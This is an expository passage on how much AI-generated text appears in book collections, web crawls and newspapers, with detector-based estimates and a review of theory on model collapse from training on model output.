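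Ebook lending services give librarians different amounts of choice. OverDrive lets librarians pick the titles. Hoopla offered its entire catalogue as a package, and according to 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library*, a library could restrict it only by setting a maximum price per loan. Hoopla has since added tools for blocking AI-generated titles or whole publishers.

Hoopla also screens incoming titles. In January 2026 it took in more than 75,000 and declined nearly 20,000 as AI-generated or low-quality. Software checks for signs such as strange sentences, doubtful author identities, unusual page counts and odd publication patterns, and trained staff then review each title it flags. Hoopla turned away about 21 percent of what publishers sent if the 75,000 are only the titles it accepted, or about 27 percent if they include the rejected ones.

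Neither percentage is an estimate of the generated share, because some of the declined titles may have been bad books by people, the screening must have missed some generated ones, and Hoopla accepts others with a label so that each library can decide. The figures also don't separate ebooks from the audiobooks and other media that Hoopla lends. They do show that a distributor can stop many titles if it makes an effort, and a developer would otherwise have to find those titles alone.

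Google Books, the search service built on Google's scans and on files from publishers, has included some generated books. In April 2024, 404 Media searched it for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of ChatGPT's answers at the time, and found dozens of books. A few were about AI and quoted the phrase, but most of those in the first eight pages of results seemed to be generated. One guide to marketing on Twitter, published in March 2024, described the site's verification rules as of September 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company and changed them. Anyone who reads a draft once will delete the phrase, so a search like this finds only the most carelessly made books and can't show how many generated books were in the index.

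Researchers were worried mainly about Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words and phrases occur in books from each year. Linguists and historians use it to follow changes in language, and generated books would distort the recent part of its charts. Google replied that none of the books 404 Media had identified had affected the results, which was to be expected because the data then ended in 2019. When asked whether it would filter out such books in future, Google said only that it would "continue to evaluate our approach". Three months later Google released new data, and it now updates them quarterly. The charts currently end in 2022, which still excludes almost everything written with ChatGPT. Google leaves out serials and badly scanned books but describes no such rule for generated ones. Whether it filters them will become a pressing question once the charts reach 2023.

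### The generated share of a book corpus

No published study appears to have measured how much generated text is in any book corpus used to train a model. The older corpora predate ChatGPT, so their generated share must be close to zero. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) lists three of these as training data: BookCorpus, a 2015 collection of about 7,000 self-published books, for GPT-3, and Project Gutenberg and Books3 for Meta's first Llama model. Anthropic's pirated libraries are also older, dating from 2021 and 2022. The share is less certain for Meta's later Llama 3, which trained on books from Library Genesis. About 2 million of the books there date from after 2000 and 0.7 million from before, but these periods are too broad to show how many came out in 2023 or later.

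For newer corpora, the release figures allow a rough calculation. Imagine a developer who acquires every English-language ebook that came out on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel count 10.23 million of them. About 3.56 million date from 2020 to 2022, which agrees with the 3.6 million in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), and practically none of those contain AI text. Taking the detector's verdicts at face value for the other years, the generated share of titles is:

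(0.41 + 0.62 + 1.62) / 10.23 = 25.9 percent

This is about half the share for 2025 alone. If 2026 repeats 2025, generated books will make up 32 percent of a corpus that also includes ebooks from 2026. Their share of the words could be quite different. If generated books are on average half as long as the others, they make up 14.8 percent of the words in the 2020–2025 corpus.

Few developers would want every ebook on Amazon. Suppose this one gives each book a weight in proportion to its readers. Let G be the generated share of titles and w the readership of an AI book relative to a human one. The weighted share is then:

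w × G / (w × G + 1 − G)

AI books receive 61 percent fewer ratings than comparable human books, so w is 0.39 and the generated share falls from 25.9 to 11.9 percent. This share is probably too high, because the 61 percent describes the difference between typical books, whereas total readership depends heavily on a few bestsellers, most of which are human-written. In the tested sample, AI books averaged 5.96 ratings and human books 82.53, which gives a w of 0.07 and a share of 2.5 percent. This second comparison favours the human books, since many of them came out earlier and had more time to collect ratings. A sensible guess lies between 2.5 and 11.9 percent, and it will rise if AI books continue to gain readers.

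A developer could instead buy only from established publishers. Their output has changed little from year to year, so about half of their books from 2020 to 2025 would date from 2023 or later, and the generated share of the corpus would be about half the share in those newer books. Nobody knows the share in the newer books. If it were 10 percent, the rate among returning authors on Amazon, 5 percent of the corpus would be generated, compared with 1 percent if it were 2 percent.

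There is little evidence for choosing between these figures. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over allegations that its author had used AI, which she denied, so a large publisher can at least come to doubt a manuscript it has accepted. Dibia found that 4.4 percent of 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers accused the book of being AI-written. The accusations that several readers independently supported with specific evidence were concentrated in a few self-published books about generative AI. This is consistent with established publishers publishing less generated text, but readers' complaints are a poor way to detect it, and a well-edited generated book might never attract one.

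## How much generated text is in web crawls

Researchers can measure generated text much better on the web than in books, because Common Crawl publishes what it collects and anyone can run a detector over a sample. For the summer of 2026, one study estimates the generated share at 10 percent and another at 24 percent, while a third found 35 percent a year earlier. Most of the disagreement comes from which pages the teams counted, and the rest from how they handled detector errors.

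### About a quarter of pages

Visokay and colleagues have the largest sample, with 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains. They used all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. In each snapshot, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain higher when many well-linked sites link to it. They drew about 20,000 domains per snapshot and picked pages at random within each domain. They included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier because a simple random sample would have contained too few of them to analyze. To make the sample represent the whole snapshot, they weighted each combination of tier, language, page length and domain type by its number of pages in the crawl.

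An estimated 23.6 percent of pages in August 2026 contained generated or AI-edited text, after correction for detector errors, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The interval is probably too narrow even if the error rates are right, because the statistical model treats pages on the same site as unrelated, though they often share an author or a template.

The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and 8.1 points a year after that. These figures leave out pages behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers, including much of social media. A developer who starts from Common Crawl doesn't get those pages either.

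This estimate relies mostly on Pangram's open detector, so a count made without it is a useful check. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for English-language sites whose prose is mostly generated, with little human input. They ran Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and gave the spread of the scores to a small classifier. The share of such sites in Common Crawl rose from 2.0 percent in late 2022 to 20.9 percent between January and July 2026.

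Pooling Binoculars scores across pages helps because 15 pages that all score slightly low are good evidence, even if none crosses the threshold. Binoculars seems weaker on individual pages, since it flagged few of those that open Pangram flagged in the larger study. On sites of known origin, the method mislabelled 0.12 percent of the human ones and missed about 2 percent of the generated ones. One false positive was a site that hosts the Bible, which language models predict easily because it appears so often in their training data. He and Govindan treat 20.9 percent as a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. The method also leaves out nearly all sites whose owners wrote the pages and had a model polish them, so a result this high supports the view that the rise in generated text is real.

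### Small sites, English pages and .com

Generated text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 it appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most-linked tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked tier. The difference hardly changes when the tiers have the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

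The overall share of generated pages rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, and the two least-linked tiers account for 17.1 of those points. Almost all of their contribution came from generated pages becoming more common within these tiers, and only 1.4 points came from the tiers making up more of the crawl.

English pages have more generated text than others. The estimates are 32.8 percent for pages only in English, 20.2 percent for pages in English and another language, and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. In February 2023 the gap between English-only and non-English pages was 0.6 percentage points.

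The non-English figure is the least certain of the three because it depends on a single detector that missed most of the generated non-English test texts. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 13.3 to 18.4 percent. The English figure is higher than the non-English one throughout, but how much higher is uncertain.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports the opposite pattern in American newspapers, with AI text in 8.0 percent of English-language articles and 31.0 percent of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. When the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, the detector became less likely to flag them, which suggests that machine translation does not explain the difference. Small bilingual papers may rely more on language models than other papers do. A single non-English average probably hides large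 differences between languages and between kinds of publisher.

The share of generated text varies even more by domain type than by language. The estimate is 29.5 percent for .com pages, 20.4 percent for .net and 14.6 percent for .org, but only 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Pew Research Center found a similar order at much lower levels, flagging 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages in the first half of 2026. A developer who favors university and government sites will therefore collect much less generated text than one who takes everything the crawler finds.

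### New pages

Dolezal and colleagues estimated the share of new web pages that are generated or AI-assisted. They sampled the Internet Archive for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month with no more than one per site, and examined the earliest saved copy of each. In the first half of 2025, Pangram classified about 35 percent of the pages as generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT. Some of these pages may have been online for years before the Archive found them, which would make the estimate for new pages too low.

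They also tested six common beliefs about what generated text is doing to the web. For each one they chose a measure, calculated it month by month and checked whether it moved with the AI share:

| Expected change | Measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied ideas | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More cheerful writing | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
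| More factual errors | Share of checked claims refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| More padding | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| More uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two effects were statistically significant. Monthly correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because anything that rose steadily from 2022 to 2025 would correlate with the AI share. But the researchers also compared AI and human pages directly. AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than human pages, and their average score for positive tone was 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human pages.

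The difference in tone is large and hard to attribute to other causes, but the difference in similarity could partly reflect subject matter. If people use models mainly for product advice and marketing, those pages would resemble one another whoever wrote them. The effect on a training corpus is much the same either way, because the added pages vary less in meaning than the same number of human-written pages would.

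The four other results don't rule out the feared effects. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The test of factual errors was especially small, with fifty people each checking claims from five articles, which makes at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. The newspaper audit, however, found that articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain made-up claims. The style measure is also crude, because even writers with very different voices use mostly the same three-letter sequences.

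Pew Research Center counted some stylistic habits in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and a set of words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. These counts do not depend on a detector, but they are a poor guide to when generated text spread, because different models have different habits and people learn to delete the well-known ones. The listed words had already reached 25.7 by early 2024 and then levelled off, while em dashes became common only in 2025.

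### Has the rise levelled off?

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, suggests that about half of new online articles are mostly generated or AI-assisted. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl. It counted an article if most of its text appeared to be generated or AI-assisted, then averaged the three detectors' results. The share was 35.9 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

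The generated share of all pages can keep rising while the generated share of new articles stays level, but it is harder to explain why the rise would speed up. If half of all new pages are generated and new pages replace old ones at a steady pace, the generated share of all pages rises more and more slowly as it approaches 50 percent. But Visokay and colleagues found that the generated share of English-only pages rose by 6.7 percentage points a year before January 2025 and by 10.8 points a year afterwards.

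Graphite looked only at articles, so shops and small businesses may still have been catching up with blogs in their use of generated text. This would fit the finding that growth was concentrated on sites with few links. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages with a model, which changes the total without adding a new article. Some of the apparent acceleration may also come from false positives, since the estimate assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once.

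Edited outlets have much less generated text than new web pages overall. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025 as generated and another 3.9 percent as mixed. The combined share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal it was 0.7 percent for news and 4.5 percent for opinion pieces, many of them by outside contributors.

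A developer who licenses a large newspaper's archive can expect it to contain little generated text, but can't rely on labels to find and remove that text. Researchers read 200 flagged articles and found only seven that disclosed the use of AI.

### From 10 percent to 24 and 35

Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and flagged 10 percent of those from July 2026. The 24 percent estimate from Visokay and colleagues covers all languages. Their estimate for English-only pages, which is the one to compare with Pew's, is 32.8 percent, or 27.6 percent if pages that mix English with another language are included. Comparing only English pages therefore widens the gap between the two studies.

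Much of this gap comes from pages with little text. The larger study set a 500-character minimum, which leaves 58 percent of Common Crawl's captures, while Pew set no minimum. If the excluded pages contain no generated text and English pages are excluded at the same rate as pages overall, 27.6 to 32.8 percent of eligible English pages is equivalent to 16 to 19 percent of all English captures.

The detector's cutoff accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two studies. Both teams used the same open detector, but Pew's setting flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, whereas the other team's setting flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages. Pew's stricter setting misses more generated pages, and Pew did not correct for the misses. If it catches 60 percent of generated pages, Pew's 10 percent implies a true share of about 15 percent, which brings the two studies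 close together. The 60 percent is a guess, because nobody has measured how many generated pages the setting catches.

Visokay and colleagues tried a similar comparison and calculated that their detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English captures. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 percent, but 10 percent is below the range. The difference in cutoffs probably explains why Pew's figure is lower.

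The age of the pages explains most of the difference between 10 and 35 percent. When Pew Research Center looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share in the July 2026 sample rose to 35 percent. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the July figure rests on at most about 1,500 pages. These pages are not a random selection, and dates are probably more common on news stories and blog posts than on business contact pages.

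A separate count of whole sites supports this explanation. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier study that used much the same method as the site count above, found that 4.3 percent of all sampled sites were mostly generated. The share was 7.3 percent among sites first crawled after ChatGPT's release and 10.1 percent among those first crawled in 2024 or 2025. Counting only the newest sites therefore raised the share by a factor of 2.3, compared with 3.5 for Pew's restriction. Part of Pew's larger increase may come from the kind of page that carries a date.

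Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35 percent, and Pew presents the two results as broadly in line. The match is partly luck. One figure describes pages that were new in early 2025. The other covers everything still online that was published between December 2022 and July 2026, including pages from 2023, when the generated share of new text was much lower. The table sets the main estimates side by side:

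| Study | Pages or sites counted | What it counts as generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more, uncorrected | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same sample, only pages dated after ChatGPT | The same | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with 500 characters of text, August 2026 | Generated or AI-edited, corrected for errors | 23.6% |
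| He and Govindan | English sites with 15 suitable pages, January–July 2026 | Sites with mostly generated prose | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site, early 2025 | Longest paragraph generated or AI-assisted | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Most of the text generated or AI-assisted | 49.9% |

For a corpus built from the latest crawl, the best starting estimate is about 24 percent for a mix of languages and about 33 percent for English alone. Pew's lower figure includes many nearly empty pages, which developers would also discard before training.

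### From a crawl to a training corpus

The generated share is probably higher when counted by tokens instead of pages, because longer pages seem more likely to contain generated text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2 percent of pages with 300 words or more contain some, compared with 16.7 percent of pages with 150 to 299 words and 15.2 percent of shorter pages. They had to assume that the detectors are equally sensitive at every length, so some of this difference could be an artefact.

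If the three groups average 800, 220 and 100 words per page, long pages contain about 85 percent of all words. Pages with generated text, which are 23.6 percent of all pages, would then contain about 28 percent of the words. Some of those words are human-written, because the count includes every word of a human page that a model has edited.

Corpora that include older crawls have a smaller share of generated text than the latest crawl. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots online, and developers use them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, an openly released corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 snapshots. If the generated share rose at the average rates given above, only about 6 percent of pages in a corpus drawn equally from every month from January 2019 to August 2026 would contain generated text, a quarter of the share in the latest crawl.

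The way developers remove duplicates can further lower the share of generated text. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb's builders removed near-identical pages within each snapshot separately. A human-written page that stayed online for eight years can therefore appear in the corpus many times, while a page generated just before the last snapshot appears once. A developer who wants a model to know about recent events has a reason to give new crawls extra weight, which would raise the share.

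Quality filters could substantially raise or lower the share of generated text because they discard most of the data. FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb selected for educational value, keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss from this kind of filtering at about 90 percent. A share of 24 percent would fall to about 14 percent if a filter kept generated pages half as often as human ones, and rise to about 39 percent if it kept them twice as often.

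Nobody seems to have published detector results for each crawl in a released corpus such as FineWeb, although this would be the obvious way to measure how much generated text the crawls contain. The closest substitute comes from He and Govindan, who scored only pages that had passed the quality filter of Dolma, another open training corpus. This filter drops pages with heavy repetition, few ordinary words or too many bullet points. About a fifth of the sites were still mostly generated, so simple rules of this kind let a lot of generated text through. But Dolma's filter is mild and removed only about 15 percent of the English pages long enough to score, so the result is little evidence of how much generated text remains in a corpus that keeps one page in ten.

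*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined whether text from Nepenthes reaches FineWeb. Some site owners run this program to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, which it generates with a simple word-chaining method, not a language model. The researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran them on archived maze pages, and 3.0 percent got through. They then searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one maze page, which the language filter had rated as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

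FineWeb's filters stop most gibberish but are much less effective against fluent text. Documents that attackers wrote to plant false or harmful material passed about as often as clean ones. Text from current language models is also fluent, so its pass rate is probably closer to that of the attackers' documents than to that of the maze pages.

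## What theory predicts about training on model output

Filters probably let most fluent generated text through, so new models will train on much of it. To predict the effect, researchers have studied models simple enough to solve exactly. Some of their theorems show errors growing forever when models train on model output, and others show errors levelling off. The results don't conflict because they rest on different assumptions, mainly about whether old human text stays in the corpus and how closely the generated text matches human text.

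### Rare words vanish by chance

Suppose a word makes up a share p of the text a model writes, and the model writes M tokens. Each token has a probability of 1 − p of being something else. If the tokens are independent of one another, the word is absent from the whole text with probability

(1 − p)^M

If p is one in a million and M is one million, the word is expected to appear once, but there is about a 37 percent chance that it won't appear at all. That chance drops to 5 percent if the word is expected three times, and to below 0.01 percent if it is expected ten times. Random sampling is therefore likely to miss only things expected to appear a handful of times in all of the model's output. Trillions of generated tokens would almost certainly include a one-in-a-million word, but could miss a fact known from only three web pages.

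In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) models what happens when training on generated text is repeated. In the simplest version, a program counts how often each word occurs in a corpus, generates new text using those frequencies as probabilities, replaces some or all of the old text with it, and counts again. A word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but its actual count changes at random. Once the count reaches zero, the word can never return, because the program writes only words it has counted. Eventually every word either vanishes or becomes the only word in the corpus. A word that starts with k of the M tokens vanishes with probability 1 − k/M. Geneticists use the same mathematics for gene variants that neither help nor harm their carriers.

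The share of text the program replaces each generation affects how long the loss takes, but not that probability. Replacing a random half of the corpus each generation produces three quarters as much chance variation as replacing all of it, so it does not delay the loss much.

Riis also ran the loop for 12 generations on the books of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that picks each word based on the previous two. When model output replaced the whole corpus in each generation, 41 to 47 percent of the distinct words survived, but only 17 to 21 percent of the distinct three-word sequences did. A model that has lost a phrase falls back on shorter, more common patterns, so its prose becomes more generic even where every word is still available. The process also removed rare misspellings that Riis planted in Austen's text, so some of what it removes is not worth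 keeping.

When the program replaced half of the corpus, 81 to 84 percent of the words survived, much more than we would expect from the theorem if the half were chosen at random. This could be because the program kept much the same block of original text each time, so the words in that block could not disappear.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved for another simple language model that training only on generated text always ends in collapse. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the number of generations until only one word is left grows in proportion to the number of tokens in each generation, so with a modern corpus it would take trillions of models. The rarest words, however, start to vanish in the first generation.

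Unlike these programs, real language models give every token some probability, including tokens they have hardly seen, so a lost word can come back. A lost fact is less likely to, because the model would have to generate the right sequence of tokens by chance.

### Generation settings that favor likely words

Chance has no preference for common words over rare ones, but the settings people use to generate text often do. The best-known setting is temperature, written τ. It changes the probability of each option i to

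p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely options. Suppose people describe something in three ways, 90, 9 and 1 percent of the time, and a model has learned these frequencies perfectly. At a temperature of 0.8, it will use them 94.4, 5.3 and 0.34 percent of the time. The rarest loses two thirds of its share in one generation, however much text the model writes. If the next model learns only from that text and writes at the same temperature, the share falls to 0.09 percent, and to 0.015 percent in the generation after that.

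In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) distinguish this narrowing of the tail from cutting it off. A common setting called top-p cuts off the tail by keeping the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and dropping the rest. With a total of 95 percent, the first two descriptions in the example are enough to reach it, so the model never writes the third.

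In a mixed corpus the effect is much weaker. If 24 percent of the text came from the model at a temperature of 0.8 and people wrote the rest, the rarest description would have a share of 0.84 percent instead of 1 percent. That is a modest loss for one generation, but every rare description in the corpus would have a similar loss.

### Errors from an imperfect fit

Real models, unlike those described so far, don't learn their training data perfectly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error that earlier work identified. The first is the sampling error described above. The second is that a model may be unable to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts most of its output in the gap between them, where there were few examples. The third is that training may stop at a worse fit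 than the model could have achieved.

Fitting errors can add false content as well as remove true content. A model that has only half learned the dose of a rarely used drug may generate a wrong dose, and the next model will learn the wrong number as readily as the right one. Unlike a chance loss, this error does not shrink when the model generates more text. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a more powerful model can reduce or amplify the noise it inherits, so greater capacity is not a reliable fix.

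### Three loops

How much these errors build up depends on what happens to the older text. Under replacement, developers discard all earlier text and train each new model only on the latest generation's output, so only the first model trains on human writing. Under accumulation, they add each generation's text to the earlier text and train the next model on all of it. With a fixed budget, text accumulates in the same way, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied this third case in *Collapse or Thrive?* because a developer's computing power may not keep pace with the growth of generated text.

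If every generation adds as much text as people wrote at the start, the tenth model trains on no human text under replacement. Under accumulation, 10 percent of its training data is human, and the same is true on average with a fixed budget. In all three loops people stop writing after the start, so the loops are more pessimistic than reality.

Accumulation prevents rare words from being lost permanently by chance, because the original text stays in the pool. If each model trains on a fixed amount of text sampled from that pool, a word that occurs once in the original and nowhere else has only a 10 percent chance of reaching the tenth model, but a later model may still train on it.

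### Errors that grow and errors that level off

The clearest comparison of replacement and accumulation comes from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, who analyzed linear regression. This method predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of d features, such as its floor area and age. People supply T examples, in which the prices include random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these examples. It then makes up new prices for the same houses, using its estimated weights and fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The average squared error of the first model is

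E₁ = σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

For the nth model, it is

replacement: E₁ × n

accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, each model has all of the previous model's error plus its own. Under accumulation, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the estimate only 1/n as far and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the squared error never rises more than 65 percent above its starting value.

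Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result on its own. To separate the two effects, the researchers considered a loop that discards the old data but generates a larger batch each time, so that the nth model still trains on n × T examples. Its error grows slowly but never stops growing:

| Error relative to the first model | Replacement | Generated data only, in growing amounts | Accumulation |
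|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd model | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10th model | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th model | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same limit beyond linear regression.

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the extra data doesn't reduce it. If people had supplied all hundred batches, the hundredth model's error would be about a hundredth of the first model's. Under accumulation, the hundredth model trains on just as many examples, but its error is 63 percent higher than the first model's.

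The theorem also assumes that each model generates data without favoring likely answers. If the three descriptions from earlier go through an accumulation loop at a temperature of 0.8, with batches of equal size and perfect learning, the rarest makes up 0.36 percent of the fifth model's corpus. Under replacement it would make up only 0.002 percent, so keeping the old text helps a lot. Accumulation stops random errors from piling up, but it only slows a consistent bias like this one. The rare description's share keeps falling because each new batch contains proportionally less of it than the corpus its model was trained on.

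Average error can also hide a loss of variety, so Kazdan and colleagues studied variance by repeatedly fitting a bell curve to data and drawing new data from it. Under replacement, the variance shrinks to zero. Under accumulation, the expected variance settles at 98 percent of the original with 100 examples per generation, and at 84 percent with only 10. They have no such theorem for a fixed budget, but in their simulations its errors were higher than under accumulation, lower than under replacement, and usually levelled off. They also tested all three loops on language models.

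### When more data stops helping

Developers have improved language models largely by training them on more text, and the gains have followed scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the amount of training data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues examined how these laws change when the training data is missing its tail.

They began with a learner that simply memorizes. The world contains items, such as facts, and the item of rank i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−β), a pattern close to that of words in ordinary language. The learner answers correctly if it has seen the item and fails otherwise. After T examples its error is roughly

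T^(−(1 − 1/β))

With β = 1.5, this is T^(−1/3), so the learner needs eight times as much data to halve its error. Now let it train on generated text that contains only the k most common items. The error becomes roughly

T^(−1/3) + k^(−1/2)

The second term does not depend on T. If the text covers 1,000 items, the error cannot fall much below 3 percent, and data beyond about 32,000 examples barely helps. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula leaves out constant factors. Each further generation trained only on the previous generation's text adds another such term.

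A small amount of human text ends the plateau in error. If 2 percent of the examples come from people, the error stays flat until about 1.6 million examples, by which time the human text has begun to cover the missing items, and then it falls again. After that, the learner improves as if it had only the human examples, and its error is about 3.7 times what it would be with a fully human corpus of the same size.

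This recovery depends on every question having one right answer, as in arithmetic. In most text, however, many words could reasonably come next, and the model has to learn how likely each one is. Even with unlimited data, a model trained on a mixed corpus learns the frequencies of the mixture rather than those of human writing. The researchers found that the error still dips late in training in this case, but less sharply.

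They also considered a developer who buys human text to fill the gap, and proved that text starting too far out in the tail is "worthless", in the sense that the scaling law goes flat again. In the example with 1,000 items, buying everything from the 2,000th item onwards would still remove about 70 percent of the remaining error. The items between 1,000 and 2,000 would still be missing, and a developer who buys only the most obscure books could easily leave such a gap.

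### A small share of wrong answers

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more alarming result. They found that even 1 percent of synthetic data can put an end to the benefits of a larger corpus. The setting is again linear regression, with n examples, of which a share s is synthetic. The synthetic answers come from a rule that differs from the true one, and c² is the average squared difference between the two. When there are many more examples than features, the error is about

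σ² × d / n + s² × c²

The first term shrinks toward zero as the corpus grows, but the second stays the same. At 1 percent synthetic data, the second term is only one ten-thousandth of c², the error of a model trained on synthetic data alone. If σ² and c² are both 1, it exceeds the first term only after 10,000 examples per feature. At 24 percent, the current estimate for web pages, it is 576 times as large and exceeds the first term after about 17 examples per feature. "As little as 1%" synthetic data is therefore enough to keep the error from reaching zero, but too little for the effect to be noticeable.

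The result assumes that the synthetic share stays constant as the corpus grows and that the synthetic answers stay equally wrong. The second assumption is questionable, because the text models write improves as the models do. However, some of their habits may persist from one model to the next, and those would behave much like the fixed error in the formula.

The researchers also consider the case where synthetic examples are marked as such and can be given less weight in training. Any constant weight above zero still leaves a floor on the error. With plenty of human data, the best choice is to drop the synthetic examples altogether, which would solve the problem for a developer who can identify them. When human data is scarce, however, Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of generated data can still help.

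The theory predicts that low-quality synthetic data does more harm as models grow, until they have about as many parameters as training examples. Beyond that point, making them larger may reduce the harm.

### Mixed data without labels

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to a developer's real situation. In each round, a share α of the new examples comes from the latest model and the rest come from people. Nobody can tell which are which, and all the old examples stay in the corpus.

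They first studied a learner that estimates an average by giving every example equal weight. If less than half of the new data is generated, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, just as it would with human data alone. Above one half, the error falls more slowly. At 75 percent, for example, halving it takes four times as many rounds instead of twice as many. If everything after the first round is generated, the error rises to π²/6 times its starting value. When new human data is mixed in, the error has no floor, unlike in *Strong Model Collapse*, because the generated data improves along with the model that produces it.

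Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method for learning to classify, picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues show that it can keep repeating a mistake, using the example of an input that appears on average once per batch. About 37 percent of the time, the first batch lacks this input, so the learner has to guess its label and may guess wrong. When the input turns up later, its label comes from the mistaken model with probability α and from a person otherwise. ERM picks the majority label. If α is above one half, wrong labels tend to outnumber right ones, and there is a real chance that they always will. At α = 0.6, there is a 20 percent chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones from the first label onwards, forever.

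Generated text makes up less than half of the web, but a model's answer to a rare question depends on the few pages that discuss it. If most pages about an obscure drug interaction repeat one model's mistake, a later model can learn the mistake instead of the correct answer, even though people wrote most of its training corpus.

The failure comes from using ERM, since other methods learn the right rule at any α below 1. One of them compares each label with the answer the previous model would have given. If the two disagree, the label must have come from a person, and the learner can treat it as reliable evidence. This works only if there is a single earlier model, the learner can consult it, and people never make mistakes. On the web, a page that contradicts one model may have come from another model.

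### Publishing what is typical and publishing what is good

People also choose which generated text to publish, and this choice matters in the second part of Riis's theory. The writers are now programs that select each word based on only the few words before it, but can first test several words ahead.

If writers with short memories publish whatever they generate, the corpus gradually loses every pattern longer than their memory. Riis calls the result shallow text. Looking ahead then brings no benefit, because the previous few words contain all the available information about what follows.

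Longer patterns can survive, however, if publication depends on a standard of quality, correctness or novelty that short-range patterns cannot meet. A detective story, for example, needs an early clue that makes sense of the ending. If a publisher accepts any chapter that reads like other chapters, such clues will disappear over time. Later writers will still have such stories to learn from if the publisher accepts only those whose endings follow from their clues. Riis proves that longer patterns can persist indefinitely under rules of this kind, and they persisted in a small simulation of 40 generations.

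The proof covers gradual rules, which make better text more likely to appear, but not hard cutoffs. It also requires a standard that depends on the longer patterns. A quality filter that ranks familiar prose higher could still make the text more uniform.

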